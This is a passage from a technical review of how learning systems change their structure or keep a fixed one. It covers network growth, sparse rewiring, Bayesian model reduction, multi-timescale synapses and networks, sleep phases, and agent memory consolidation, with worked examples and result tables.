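The system adds a unit only if the unit raises the score by a set percentage and by a set minimum amount. It then looks for another, and stops when no candidate qualifies. This limits how many units it can add at once, because the score cannot exceed the value for the whole list of errors, which is 12.5 in the example. If each unit had to raise the score by at least 50 percent, the system could add no more than two, since three would take the score from 4.5 to above 15. The same test can compare an extra layer with an extra unit. Calculating the exact score takes a lot of computation, so Mitchell and colleagues also derive a lower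 bound on the gain from each candidate that takes less.

A simpler approach uses only the gradient. In *GradMax*, Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2022) set each new unit's incoming weights to zero, so that the unit initially has no effect. They then choose its outgoing weights, within a limit on their size, to make the gradients for the incoming weights as large as possible. A large gradient should let the unit improve quickly over the next steps. They suggest that the same calculation could determine where and when to grow, but in their experiments they fixed the schedule in advance to compare ways of setting the new weights.

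Evci and colleagues tested this by training small networks to imitate other networks. One grew from 25 hidden units to 50 and did as well as a network that had 50 from the start, while using about three quarters of the computation. When networks grew from 5 hidden units to 10, every growing method they tried did worse than starting with 10, though their own method narrowed the gap. Growing did not beat starting at full size in either case, so these experiments support growth as a way to save computation, which matters most when nobody knows the right size in advance.

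### Rewiring at a constant size

If an agent only ever adds units, it becomes steadily more expensive to run. Rewiring avoids this by removing one connection for each one it adds. A widely used example is RigL, which Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Rigging the Lottery*. It trains sparse networks, in which most of the possible connections are absent, and works as follows:

1. Choose how many connections each layer may have, and place them at random.
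2. Train the weights of these connections for 100 steps.
3. In each layer, remove a fraction of the connections, starting with the weights closest to zero.
4. Compute the gradient for every absent connection, and add as many connections as were removed, choosing those with the largest gradients.
5. Give the new connections a weight of zero, and return to step 2.

The network can compute a gradient even for a connection that does not exist, by multiplying the activity of the sending unit by the error signal at the receiving unit, both of which it already computes. This gradient indicates how quickly the loss would change if the weight moved away from zero. Computing it for every absent connection takes extra work, but the system does this only once every 100 steps. A connection that has just been removed can return immediately if its gradient is large enough, although it loses its old weight.

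The fraction of connections replaced falls during training, according to

*f*(*t*) = (α/2)(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*ₑₙ𝒹)),

where α is 0.3 and *T*ₑₙ𝒹 is the step at which rewiring stops. A layer with 1,000 possible connections and 100 actual ones would replace about 30 of them at first, 15 halfway through, and almost none near the end. In the ImageNet experiments, rewiring stopped after 25,000 of the 32,000 training steps. Research on brain-like networks offers some support for this kind of schedule. Tiddia and colleagues cite work by Navlakha and colleagues suggesting that networks become more efficient if the rate of pruning slowly falls.

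Evci and colleagues compared RigL with several alternatives on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. With all its connections, ResNet-50 classified 76.8 percent of the ImageNet test images correctly. The table gives the percentages for sparse versions and for smaller full networks with the same number of parameters as the sparse ones.

| Method | 80% of connections absent | 90% of connections absent |
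|---|---|---|
| Random connections that never change | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Smaller network with all its connections | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| Rewiring, with new connections chosen at random | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| RigL | 74.6 | 72.0 |
| RigL, trained five times as long | 76.6 | 75.7 |

The first and fourth rows give the fairest test of rewiring, because the two networks have the same number of connections and use about the same amount of computation. RigL was 4.0 points more accurate at 80 percent sparsity and 6.2 points more accurate at 90 percent. Random rewiring accounted for more than half of each gain, and using the gradient to choose the new connections accounted for the rest.

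RigL's advantage is less clear over pruning, which starts with all the connections and gradually removes most of them. With one and a half times the usual training, pruning reached 76.5 percent accuracy at 80 percent sparsity, almost the same as the longest RigL runs, and needed less computation. At 90 percent sparsity, RigL reached 75.7 percent against pruning's 75.2 and needed less computation. RigL also never has to hold the full network in memory, so it could train networks too large to train with all their connections. Evci and colleagues could not test this properly because the hardware and software of the time did not support sparse networks well.

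"Rigging the Lottery" also investigated why rewiring helps. When a network had been trained with fixed sparse connections, more training with the same connections did not lead to a better solution, but training with RigL did. The paper also looked for a path from this network to a better one found by pruning, along which the loss would never rise much. It found no such path using only the connections in the two sparse networks, but did find one when all possible connections were allowed. It seems that a sparse network can get stuck because the weights it would need to change do not exist, and rewiring makes some of them available.

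These results are limited evidence about lifelong learning. On a text-prediction task, RigL beat the other sparse training methods but not pruning. More importantly, each network learned a single unchanging task, and rewiring slowed and stopped on a schedule that depended on knowing when training would end. An agent that keeps getting new tasks would have to keep rewiring. Continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces little-used units with new ones, is designed for that situation.

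RigL also needs an error signal from the network's output. The rule that Ravichandran and colleagues built into their image-recognition network, a type known as BCPNN, uses only information available at the two ends of a connection, which makes it more like the brain. Every *T*ₛwₐₚ = 500 training steps, it compares the silent connections with the active ones, as described earlier, using a usage score:

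usage = (mutual information between the two ends) / (number of active connections from that input)

Mutual information measures how much the state of one end of a connection reveals about the state of the other. Suppose a pixel and a hidden feature are each on half the time. Their mutual information is zero if they are independent and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they always switch on and off together. The usage score divides this by the number of active connections from the pixel, so that the most informative pixels don't end up with all the connections. With three active connections already coming from the pixel, a mutual information of 0.69 gives a score of about 0.23.

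For each group of hidden units, the rule compares the highest-scoring silent connection with the lowest-scoring active one, and swaps them if the silent connection's score is more than 1.1 times the active one's. A silent connection with a score of 0.23 would replace an active one with a score of 0.20, but not one with 0.22. This margin prevents the network from switching back and forth between connections that are almost equally useful. The rule can make up to 100 swaps per group at a time, and the number of active connections in each group never changes.

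Ravichandran and colleagues followed this process on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each group's connections started out randomly scattered but soon gathered into compact patches of the image, although the rule did not use any information about which pixels were neighbours. The wiring had largely settled after about 5,000 training images, or ten rounds of rewiring. To measure the benefit, they trained a simple classifier on the activity of the hidden units and compared three kinds of wiring.

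| Dataset | Fixed random connections | Fixed square patches chosen by the designers | Rewired connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 53.3% | 55.2% | 61.2% |

On images, the rule produced wiring at least as good as the layout a designer would choose. It helped much less on data without a spatial layout. On malware detection, accuracy rose from 93.4 to 93.5 percent, and on two sets of molecules the gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The network is also far from the best available, as Ravichandran and colleagues list a conventional network that scores 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10.

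### Choosing between models by their evidence

RigL removes connections with small weights, and Ravichandran and colleagues' rule relies on usage. Both criteria are rough guides to whether a connection is worth keeping. Bayesian statistics offers a more principled test, which researchers in active inference use to decide which parts a model should have. Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and some engineers build agents based on it.

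An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of how the world produces its observations. Active inference separates three processes by speed. Inference is the fastest and estimates the current state of the world, such as where a ball is now. Parameter learning is slower because it combines many observations, for example to estimate how fast balls fall. The slowest process, choosing between models, corresponds to structural change. It determines which parameters and hidden causes the model should contain, such as whether there are one or two kinds of ball.

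All three processes try to increase the same quantity, the model evidence. This is the probability that a model *m* gives to the observed data *y*, averaged over all the parameter values θ that the model considered possible beforehand. Its logarithm is fit minus complexity:

ln *p*(*y* | *m*) = E_q[ln *p*(*y* | θ, *m*)] − KL[*q*(θ) ‖ *p*(θ | *m*)]

Here *p*(θ | *m*) is the prior, the probabilities of the parameter values before the data arrive, and *q*(θ) is the posterior, their probabilities afterwards. The first term is the average fit to the data under the posterior. The second term, complexity, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. An extra parameter is worth having only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to complexity. For most realistic models the exact posterior is too hard to compute. With an approximate posterior,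 the right-hand side is a lower bound on the log evidence.

Comparing two models in this way would normally mean fitting both to the data. Bayesian model reduction, which Friston and colleagues developed, avoids this when the second model is a simpler version of the first. Removing a connection is the same as adopting a prior under which its weight is certainly zero. By Bayes' rule, the full model's posterior at any weight is

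*q*(θ) = *p*(*y* | θ) *p*(θ) / *p*(*y* | full).

At θ = 0, the term *p*(*y* | θ) is the evidence for the model without the connection. Rearranging gives

*p*(*y* | reduced) / *p*(*y* | full) = *q*(0) / *p*(0).

The agent already has both densities on the right, so it can judge the smaller model without training it.

Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After training, the posterior has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At zero, the posterior density is 1.76 and the prior density is 0.40, a ratio of about 4.4. The data are therefore 4.4 times as probable without the connection, and the agent should remove it. Removing it raises the log evidence by 1.48, of which 1.13 comes from lower complexity and 0.35 from better average fit. The fit improves because the full model averages over many values of the weight that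 the data did not rule out, and some of them predict the data badly. If the posterior mean were 0.6, the data would be 18 times as probable with the connection, and the agent should keep it.

This test can disagree with a rule that removes the smallest weights. If the posterior mean is 0.1 but the standard deviation is only 0.02, the weight is small but almost certainly not zero. The data are then more than 5,000 times as probable with the connection as without it. RigL would treat the two weights of 0.1 the same way.

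The result also depends on the prior. In the first example, a prior ten times as wide would raise the ratio in favour of removal from 4.4 to about 43 with the same data. Someone therefore has to choose the priors, much as someone had to choose the fraction of connections that RigL replaces. Bayesian model reduction can also assess only the removal of parts that a model already has, so an agent needs a different method to propose new ones.

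### An agent that grows and merges as it plays

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that combines such a growth method with Bayesian model reduction. The agent, also called AXIOM, uses four mixture models instead of a neural network and learns without gradient descent. Each mixture model represents its data with a set of simple components. The first model groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types. The third stores simple movements, such as that of a ball in free flight. The fourth uses an object's position and type, the nearest other object and the agent's action to predict the next movement and the reward that will follow.

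AXIOM can add a component whenever new data arrive. It first calculates how well each existing component explains the new data point, as a log probability density. It then compares the best of these values with a threshold:

τ = ln *p*₀(*y*) + ln α

Here *p*₀(*y*) is the density that an empty, untrained component would give to the data point, and α sets how readily the model grows. Suppose the best existing component gives a log density of −6 and an empty one gives −5. With α = 0.5, the threshold is about −5.7, which is above −6, so the agent creates a new component. With α = 0.1, the threshold drops to about −7.3 and the agent assigns the data point to the existing component. Each model in AXIOM has a maximum number of components.

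The reduction step runs every 500 frames and applies only to the fourth model. The agent tries merging pairs of similar components, using data generated from its own model. It gates each merger, keeping it only if the merged model is better at predicting rewards and movements, by a measure based on free energy. Merging helps the agent to generalise. At first, AXIOM might have a separate component for each time a ball hit the bottom of the screen and the agent lost points. Merging these components produces a general expectation that a ball hitting the bottom loses points.

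Only the merging is slow, however. AXIOM updates its parameters and can add new components at every frame, so it grows on the same timescale as it learns its parameters. In the theory, by contrast, all choices between models are slower than parameter learning.

The researchers tested AXIOM on ten simple games they had designed for the purpose. They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two deep-learning agents known for learning from little data. Each agent played for 10,000 steps, and the table gives the total reward, averaged over ten runs.

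| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 |

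The AXIOM agent had a higher average than both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, with very large leads in Gold and Hunt. It tied for the highest average in Aviate and Jump, and came last in Cross and Drive. *AXIOM* claims that the agent did at least as well as the other two in every game, which these averages do not support. The agent was much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

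The last column is better evidence about structural change because it compares AXIOM with a version of itself that doesn't merge components. Without merging, the average reward fell by about three quarters in Gold and Hunt, where the agent has to apply what it learns in one part of the screen to others. But in Cross, the agent did better without merging. The researchers attribute this to early merging making the agent less curious about unexplored situations.

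The experiments provide less evidence for growth. None of the variants started with a fixed set of components, so the results don't show how much AXIOM gained by adding them during play. The comparison with BBF and DreamerV3 doesn't show this either, because AXIOM also has built-in assumptions that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand, and they hope future versions will learn them from data.

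Another test changed the game halfway through. When the researchers altered the shapes of the objects, AXIOM still recognised them and played almost as well as before. When they altered the colours, it treated the objects as new types, added components for them and had to relearn how they behaved. Its performance dipped slightly and then recovered. Growth let the agent adapt, but it used the new components to relearn what it had already learned. Making it identify objects by shape alone after the colour change could restore its performance, but this required the researchers to know in advance which differences mattered.

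## The case for a fixed structure

New components gave AXIOM room to learn after the colour change but did not carry over what it already knew. The case for a fixed structure is that lifelong learning depends mainly on how long each change to the weights lasts. A designer can control this by giving an agent parameters that change at different speeds, so that fast ones absorb new experience and slow ones keep what recurs. On this view, consolidation requires slow parameters but no change to the agent's units or connections.

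Complementary learning systems theory has this form, and so does an early method for artificial networks, elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. After the network has learned a task, the method records the value *w\*ᵢ* of each weight and estimates its importance *Fᵢ* to that task. On the next task, training minimises

L(*w*) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *Fᵢ* (*wᵢ* − *w\*ᵢ*)²

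The second term penalises changes to important weights. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1. Important weights therefore change slowly, while unimportant ones can still change easily. The original method requires a signal when one task ends and the next begins. As protected weights accumulate, fewer are left for new learning.

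### Synapses with several speeds

A real synapse has a limited range of strengths. In models from the 1980s that left out this limit, the number of memories a network can hold grows in proportion to its size. When the limit is included, later memories soon overwrite earlier ones if synapses change readily, but synapses that rarely change record little about each memory. This tradeoff is called the stability–plasticity dilemma.

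Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in 2016, designed a synapse that largely escapes this trade-off. They consider *N* synapses that receive a steady stream of memories, each of which pushes every synapse up or down at random. The signal of one memory is the match between its original pattern of pushes and the current strengths of the synapses, and all the other memories add noise. If a push still counts with weight *r*(*t*) after *t* further memories, the ratio of signal to noise is

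SNR(*t*) = √( *N* *r*(*t*)² / Σ *r*² ),

where the sum covers the ages of all the other memories. A memory lasts until this ratio falls below 1.

A slow decay preserves the signal but also lets more old memories contribute noise. If *r*(*t*) = 1/√*t*, the squares of *r*(*t*) add up to 14.4 over a million memories. With the slower decay 1/*t*^¼, they add up to about 2,000. The strengths would then vary far too widely for a real synapse. Benna and Fusi conclude that 1/√*t* is about the slowest power-law decay that a synapse can sustain.

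The table uses the formula to show how many later memories it takes to lose a memory at each of three rates of decay. The last row is for traces that disappear completely after *N* memories.

| Decay of the memory signal | 1 million synapses | 100 million synapses | Growth with *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple synapse: each new memory erases a tenth of the trace | 59 | 81 | log *N* |
| 1/*t*, as in an earlier model of complex synapses | 780 | 7,800 | √*N* |
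| 1/√*t* | 69,000 | 5.3 million | *N*/log *N* |

A simple synapse can also reach √*N* if it changes rarely enough, but then each memory starts out very weak.

To produce the 1/√*t* decay, Benna and Fusi give each synapse a chain of *m* variables. The first, *u*₁, is the synapse's strength. The others are hidden and represent slower biochemical processes. With one memory per time step, the chain follows these rules:

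*u*₁ ← *u*₁ + *I* − ⅛(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

*uₖ* ← *uₖ* + 4⁻ᵏ(*uₖ*₋₁ − *uₖ*) − ½·4⁻ᵏ(*uₖ* − *uₖ*₊₁), for *k* ≥ 2

Here *I* is +1 if the memory strengthens the synapse and −1 if the memory weakens it. The last variable has no neighbour on its far side, so the model uses zero in place of the missing value, which makes the chain leak very slowly.

Benna and Fusi compare the variables to the levels of liquid in a row of beakers joined by tubes. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube is half as wide. Strengthening the synapse pours liquid into the first beaker, and the liquid gradually spreads along the row.

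Suppose all the levels start at zero and one memory raises *u*₁ to 1. If nothing else happens for two steps, *u*₁ falls to 0.773 while *u*₂ rises to 0.111 and *u*₃ to 0.001. A second memory then weakens the synapse, lowering *u*₁ to −0.309. On the next step *u*₁ recovers to −0.252, and about a third of that recovery comes from the trace of the first memory in *u*₂. So the slow variables store a memory and also push the synapse's strength back towards it.

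This two-way flow is essential. Benna and Fusi show that a synapse whose variables do not interact can also achieve the 1/√*t* decay, but it needs so many slow variables that the initial signal becomes much weaker. Memory lifetime then grows only as √*N*.

The chain can be short because each variable is about four times slower than the one before. With *m* variables, the slowest timescale is roughly 2²ᵐ⁺¹ memories, so ten variables cover about two million. A row of identical beakers would need more than a thousand to cover the same range. In simulations with 5.4 billion synapses, memory lifetime grew exponentially as Benna and Fusi increased *m* from 4 to 10, and the initial signal weakened only slightly. They estimate that a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses could hold almost ten million times as many memories as earlier models allowed. This is the ratio of *N* to √*N*, and including the logarithm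 would reduce it by a factor of about 32.

The model also reproduces some known features of memory. A synapse resists weakening more after 50 strengthening events in a row than after five, even if its strength is the same, because the deeper beakers are fuller. Repeated events leave the most lasting change when they are moderately spaced.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The pushes must be random and unrelated to each other, strengthening and weakening must balance, and the calculation assumes an observer who can read every synapse. In two simulated networks that had to retrieve their own memories, capacity grew in proportion to the number of neurons, which is much smaller than the number of synapses. An agent's experiences are also usually related to each other. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) tested the chain in agents that learn from reward because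 their weight changes were expected to be correlated.

Even so, Benna and Fusi's model counters one of the main arguments for structural change. In the rewiring model by Tiddia and colleagues, permanent connections eventually use up the network. Benna and Fusi's synapses always have room for a new memory because old memories fade gradually. The number of memories they can hold at once is still finite, and increasing it requires more synapses.

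According to *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021), the slow variables could be spread over several neurons or brain areas rather than all being inside one synapse, and replay would carry information between them. The slowest variables may need only two levels, which a cell could maintain for years more easily than a finely graded value.

### Networks with several speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Most language models are transformers, in which attention brings in information from earlier tokens in the current text and feed-forward blocks process each token using weights learned in training. Behrouz and colleagues see these as two extremes of speed, since attention adapts to every new token while the feed-forward weights never change after training. Their continuum memory system covers the speeds in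 between with a chain of feed-forward blocks that learn at different intervals.

Each block passes its output to the next. Block *l* adds up its gradients for *C*(*l*) steps and then makes one update:

θₗ ← θₗ − Σ ηₗ ∇L(θₗ, *xₜ*), summed over the last *C*(*l*) steps

Here θₗ stands for the block's weights, ηₗ for its step size and *xₜ* for the input at step *t*. The weights stay the same between updates.

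Suppose one block updates every 1,000 steps and another every 10,000. Each block is a single weight trained to match a target, with step sizes chosen so that each update sets the weight to the average target since its last update. If the target is 1 for 9,000 steps and then 0 for 1,000, the fast weight ends at 0, with no trace of the earlier target. The slow weight ends at 0.9 because its single update averages over all 10,000 steps.

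But if the target stays at 0, the slow weight also drops to 0 at step 20,000, so updating less often has only delayed the forgetting. A smaller step size would delay it further, but a way for old knowledge to return to the fast block could prevent it. Behrouz and colleagues provide one by having slower levels learn the starting weights of faster ones. In one version of their system, the fast block in this example would make ten updates and then return to a starting point learned by the slow block. This could restore knowledge the fast block had lost, much as Benna and Fusi's slow variables push a synapse back towards an old memory. Behrouz and colleagues argue for this effect in words but do not derive a forgetting curve or a capacity.

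The full model, Hope, places this chain after a module that changes its own weights as it processes text. The module generates some of its own training targets and step sizes, so Hope modifies itself, but only its parameters change. A variant called Hope-Attention uses ordinary attention instead of that module.

To test continual learning directly, Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters, gave their feed-forward blocks different update intervals, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn new categories of text in stages, on three datasets with 70 to 150 categories each. They were more accurate than models that used elastic weight consolidation, unmodified Llama models that relied on examples in their context, and a method with a separate external learner.

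In another test, models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. An ordinary model translated much worse when it received the languages one after the other than when it learned each separately. Each extra level of memory reduced this drop in quality, and a version of Hope with three extra levels almost matched the ordinary model's results on the separate languages. This is the paper's best evidence that several speeds reduce forgetting, although it covers only two languages.

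The researchers also trained models from scratch. The table compares Hope with a standard transformer, in percent.

| Test | Transformer | Hope |
|---|---|---|
| Average on language and common-sense tests, 760 million parameters | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| The same tests, 1.3 billion parameters | 53.4 | 58.0 |
| Finding a long identifier in 16,000 tokens of text | 40.8 | 24.8 |
| Finding the right item among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 14.8 |
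| Recalling details from documents (FDA dataset) | 67.3 | 41.9 |

Hope does better than the transformer on general language tests but much worse when it has to recover an exact detail. It compresses earlier text into weights, whereas attention keeps a separate record of every token. Hope-Attention, which combines attention with the chain of blocks, roughly matches the transformer on the two search tasks.

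The chain also does not account for most of Hope's advantage on general language tests. When Behrouz and colleagues removed it, average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 58.1 to 57.3 percent. Removing the part of the other module that generates the values it stores reduced accuracy to 55.1 percent. However, these tests do not measure forgetting, which the chain is meant to reduce. The experiments show that varying the speed of learning can help a fixed structure, but not that it makes growth unnecessary, because none of them compares Hope with a network that grows.

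### Turning context into fast weights

A fixed network can also spend more computation on what it has already seen. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a sleep phase for this purpose. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper for 2026 under an earlier title, *Language Models Need Sleep*. A separate framework from Google also uses a sleep phase but adds parameters during it.

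Lee and colleagues start with a model that has two kinds of memory. Attention keeps a record of recent tokens in a cache, which grows with the length of the text. Other layers store information in fast weights, a matrix *S* of fixed size that changes as the model reads:

*S* ← α*S* + β*v k*ᵀ

Each token supplies a key *k* and a value *v*. α controls how much of the old matrix *S* remains, and β controls how strongly the new pair is added to it. The model retrieves a value by multiplying *S* by a query. For example, if *S* starts at zero, α and β are 1, the key is (1, 0) and the value is 3, then *S* becomes (3, 0), and the query (1, 0) returns 3.

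When the cache is full, the model processes the cached text *N* times, updating *S* on each pass, and then clears the cache. It receives no new input during these passes. Afterwards it answers questions in a single pass, so the extra work does not slow its answers. Training adjusts the ordinary weights so that the repeated passes leave useful information in *S*.

The first test used Rule 110, a procedure that repeatedly updates each digit in a string of ones and zeros based on that digit and its two neighbours. The model read four 24-digit strings and lost access to each one before reading the next. It then had to give the first digit each string would have after a set number of updates. More updates made the task harder without increasing the amount of information to store.

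For 32 rewrites, a model that made only one pass got all four digits right about 10 percent of the time after training on nearly 5 billion tokens, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. Models that made two passes were right about 20 percent of the time, and those that made three or four were right more than 30 percent of the time. The models had the same number of weights and the same size of memory, so the one-pass model failed because it lacked computation rather than capacity.

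A similar pattern appeared on GSM-Infinite, a set of generated arithmetic word problems with irrelevant text mixed in. Lee and colleagues adapted Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model. On problems that needed six operations, its accuracy rose from 41.9 percent with one pass to 61.5 percent with four. On problems that needed eight, it rose from 21.0 to 27.2 percent. Jet-Nemotron, a 2-billion-parameter model, gained less on six-operation problems, rising from 74.2 to 81.2 percent with six passes.

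These results are a reason not to add layers every time a network fails. Running the same layers again also gives a network more steps of computation, without adding weights. But training this way takes roughly *N* times as long and can become unstable. The experiments also provide little evidence about lifelong learning, because *S* starts from zero for each new sequence and nothing moves from it into the model's permanent weights.

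### Reorganising an external memory

The most conservative approach leaves the network unchanged and improves the notes it works from. Anthropic offers this feature, called dreaming, to developers who build agents on its Claude models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that the company had announced it at its developer conference.

The agents save notes in a memory store, a collection of files they can read in later sessions. Each agent writes its notes as it works, without reorganising the whole store. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that the store gradually fills with duplicates, contradictions and out-of-date entries. A dream is a separate job in which a Claude model reads one memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns it has found across the sessions. It produces a new store and leaves the old one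 unchanged. A dream usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours.

According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let dreams update an agent's memory automatically or review the changes first. The second option is a gate in which a person's review serves as the test. Anthropic also reports that agents built by the legal software company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. The figure comes from Harvey's own tests, and Anthropic gives neither the starting rate nor details of the tasks, so it is weak evidence of how much dreaming helps in general.

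Dreaming, like systems consolidation, slowly reworks recent experience while the agent is not using it, but it never changes the model's weights. A saved note can still change how an agent works, for instance by describing a better procedure. In that respect it is similar to the standing instructions that Liu and van der Schaar count as part of an agent.

### Is a better notebook a form of learning?

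Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that systems of this kind look things up rather than learn. They compare an agent's notes to a diary. Someone who writes down a lesson benefits from it only when they consult the diary, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. An agent with fixed weights begins every session with the same abilities, however many notes it has collected and however well they are organised.

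Xu and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about combining ideas. Suppose a field has *k* concepts and a task requires the agent to combine any two of them. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs. The agent answers correctly for the *n* pairs in its notes. For other pairs it has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves, and it succeeds with a probability of at most *a*. If *P* is the total number of pairs, its overall accuracy is at most

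*n*/*P* + (1 − *n*/*P*)*a*

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If *a* is 0.5, the agent needs notes on 80 percent of them, or 3,960 pairs, to reach 90 percent accuracy. With 200 concepts it needs notes on 15,920 pairs. A system that learns the rule for combining concepts in its weights may need far fewer examples, because the number depends on how complex the rule is. For binary answers, the measure of complexity in the theorem is the VC dimension. If the rule is simple, the number of examples need not grow with the number of concepts.

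The best reply is that notes can contain rules as well as examples. Suppose each concept has a code number, and combining two concepts means adding their numbers and keeping the last two digits. One note stating this rule covers all 4,950 pairs, provided the model can do the arithmetic. Language models can also infer some rules from examples in their context. Applying a stated rule or inferring one raises *a*, and once *a* reaches 0.9, the theorem no longer requires the agent to store any pairs to achieve 90 percent accuracy. A dream that turns many sessions into one general instruction could have this effect.

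Xu and colleagues accept this reply and limit their claim to tasks where a model cannot work out the rule well enough from its context. They cite one comparison in which agents did better when they stored their reflections in weights, especially on new types of question, and others in which retrieval did as well or better. They have not compared the two approaches on leading models using equal computation. The theorem gives a condition under which notes are inefficient, but no one has yet measured how often real tasks meet it.

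Part of their objection holds even when notes work well. The agent loses an ability that depends on a note if it fails to retrieve that note, and a rule in its context takes up space every time it is used. But people can inspect and correct notes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or delete an entry. Xu and colleagues agree that harmful information is harder to find and remove once training has put it into a model's weights.

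They therefore recommend keeping temporary or personal information in notes and moving only selected lessons into weights, after tests for forgetting and security. They list Nested Learning as one possible method for this change to the parameters. Their objection is a reason to update the weights, but an agent could do that without adding units.

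## A sleep phase that adds capacity

An agent can move lessons into its existing weights, but those weights may run out of room. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) see this as a limit of Nested Learning, which Behrouz also led. Nested Learning passes knowledge along a chain of blocks, from fast to slow, which postpones forgetting but doesn't add capacity. They therefore propose a sleep phase in which a slower block gains new parameters before it receives new knowledge. Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (October 27, 2026) introduced the design to a wider audience. This sleep phase is unrelated to the one in Lee and colleagues' work.

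While the model is awake, it processes new input, and its fast blocks learn from that input. During sleep, it receives little or no input and trains on text it generates. Sleep begins whenever a block is due for an update, because the update may overwrite what the block has recently learned.

If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the fast block transfers its knowledge ten times before the slow block updates once. If all ten transfers changed the same weights, the later ones could damage the earlier ones. Behrouz and colleagues instead give each transfer its own new parameters.

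Each block is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a router that chooses which of them process each token. The new parameters form an additional expert, which is low-rank, meaning that it passes its input through a narrow middle layer. If the input and output have 1,000 numbers each and the middle layer has ten units, the expert needs 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 weights, while a full matrix would need a million.

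### One sleep step

When the fast block is due for an update, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the fast block's new weights from the gradients it has accumulated, but do not apply them yet.
2. Add a low-rank expert to the next slower block.
3. Distil the old model into the enlarged one, training only the new expert and freezing all other weights.
4. Apply the fast block's update.
5. Reset the temporary experts that the fast block gained in earlier sleeps, and put the slower block's new expert into use.

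In step 3, the teacher is the old model, which still has the fast block's old weights and temporary experts. The student is the model as it will be after the sleep, with the fast block's new weights, no temporary experts in that block, and the new expert in the slower one. The new expert therefore has to make up for whatever the update and the reset would take away.

As a simplified example, suppose the blocks' contributions to an output add up. The old model produces 1.0, of which 0.6 comes from the fast block's ordinary weights, 0.3 from its temporary experts and 0.1 from the slower block. The update will reduce the ordinary weights' contribution to 0.4, and the reset will remove the temporary experts' contribution. Without the new expert, the output would be 0.5, so distillation trains that expert to supply the missing 0.5. If the system applied the update before distillation, the teacher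 would produce only 0.8, and the new expert could not recover the lost 0.2.

If distillation worked perfectly, the model would give the same outputs after the sleep as before, at least on the kinds of text used in training. But more of its knowledge would be in a slower block, and the fast block's temporary experts would be free for reuse. Unlike Net2Net, distillation only approximates the old outputs, so small errors could build up over many sleeps.

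Freezing the old weights prevents distillation from overwriting them. The model could still lose some old skills, because the router might send familiar inputs to the new expert and change the model's response to them.

### How the old model trains the larger one

Distillation usually trains a small model to imitate a large one. Behrouz and colleagues train a larger model to imitate a smaller one, which they call knowledge seeding. This is harder than ordinary distillation because a student with more capacity than its teacher may use that capacity poorly if it trains only on the teacher's text, and a model in its sleep phase has little access to outside data.

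Their solution is to train on text from both models. For each token, the method compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the possible next tokens, and training reduces the difference between them. The loss is

L = (1 − λ) *D*(teacher's text) + λ *D*(student's text),

where *D* is the average difference on each kind of text and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the student sees only text that the teacher wrote and gets no correction for mistakes that the teacher would not make. Including the student's own text exposes those mistakes.

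Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained this way had access to the teacher's knowledge but did not use it well. They therefore added imitation training, a form of reinforcement learning. The student sees the beginning of a text that the teacher wrote and has to continue it. Its reward is

*r* = γ *r*ₛₑₘ + (1 − γ) *r*ₐᵦₛ.

The first term is 1 if a separate, frozen model classifies the two continuations as having the same meaning, and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how closely their wording matches. It takes the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divides this by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. If the number of changes exceeds a set threshold, the second term is 0.

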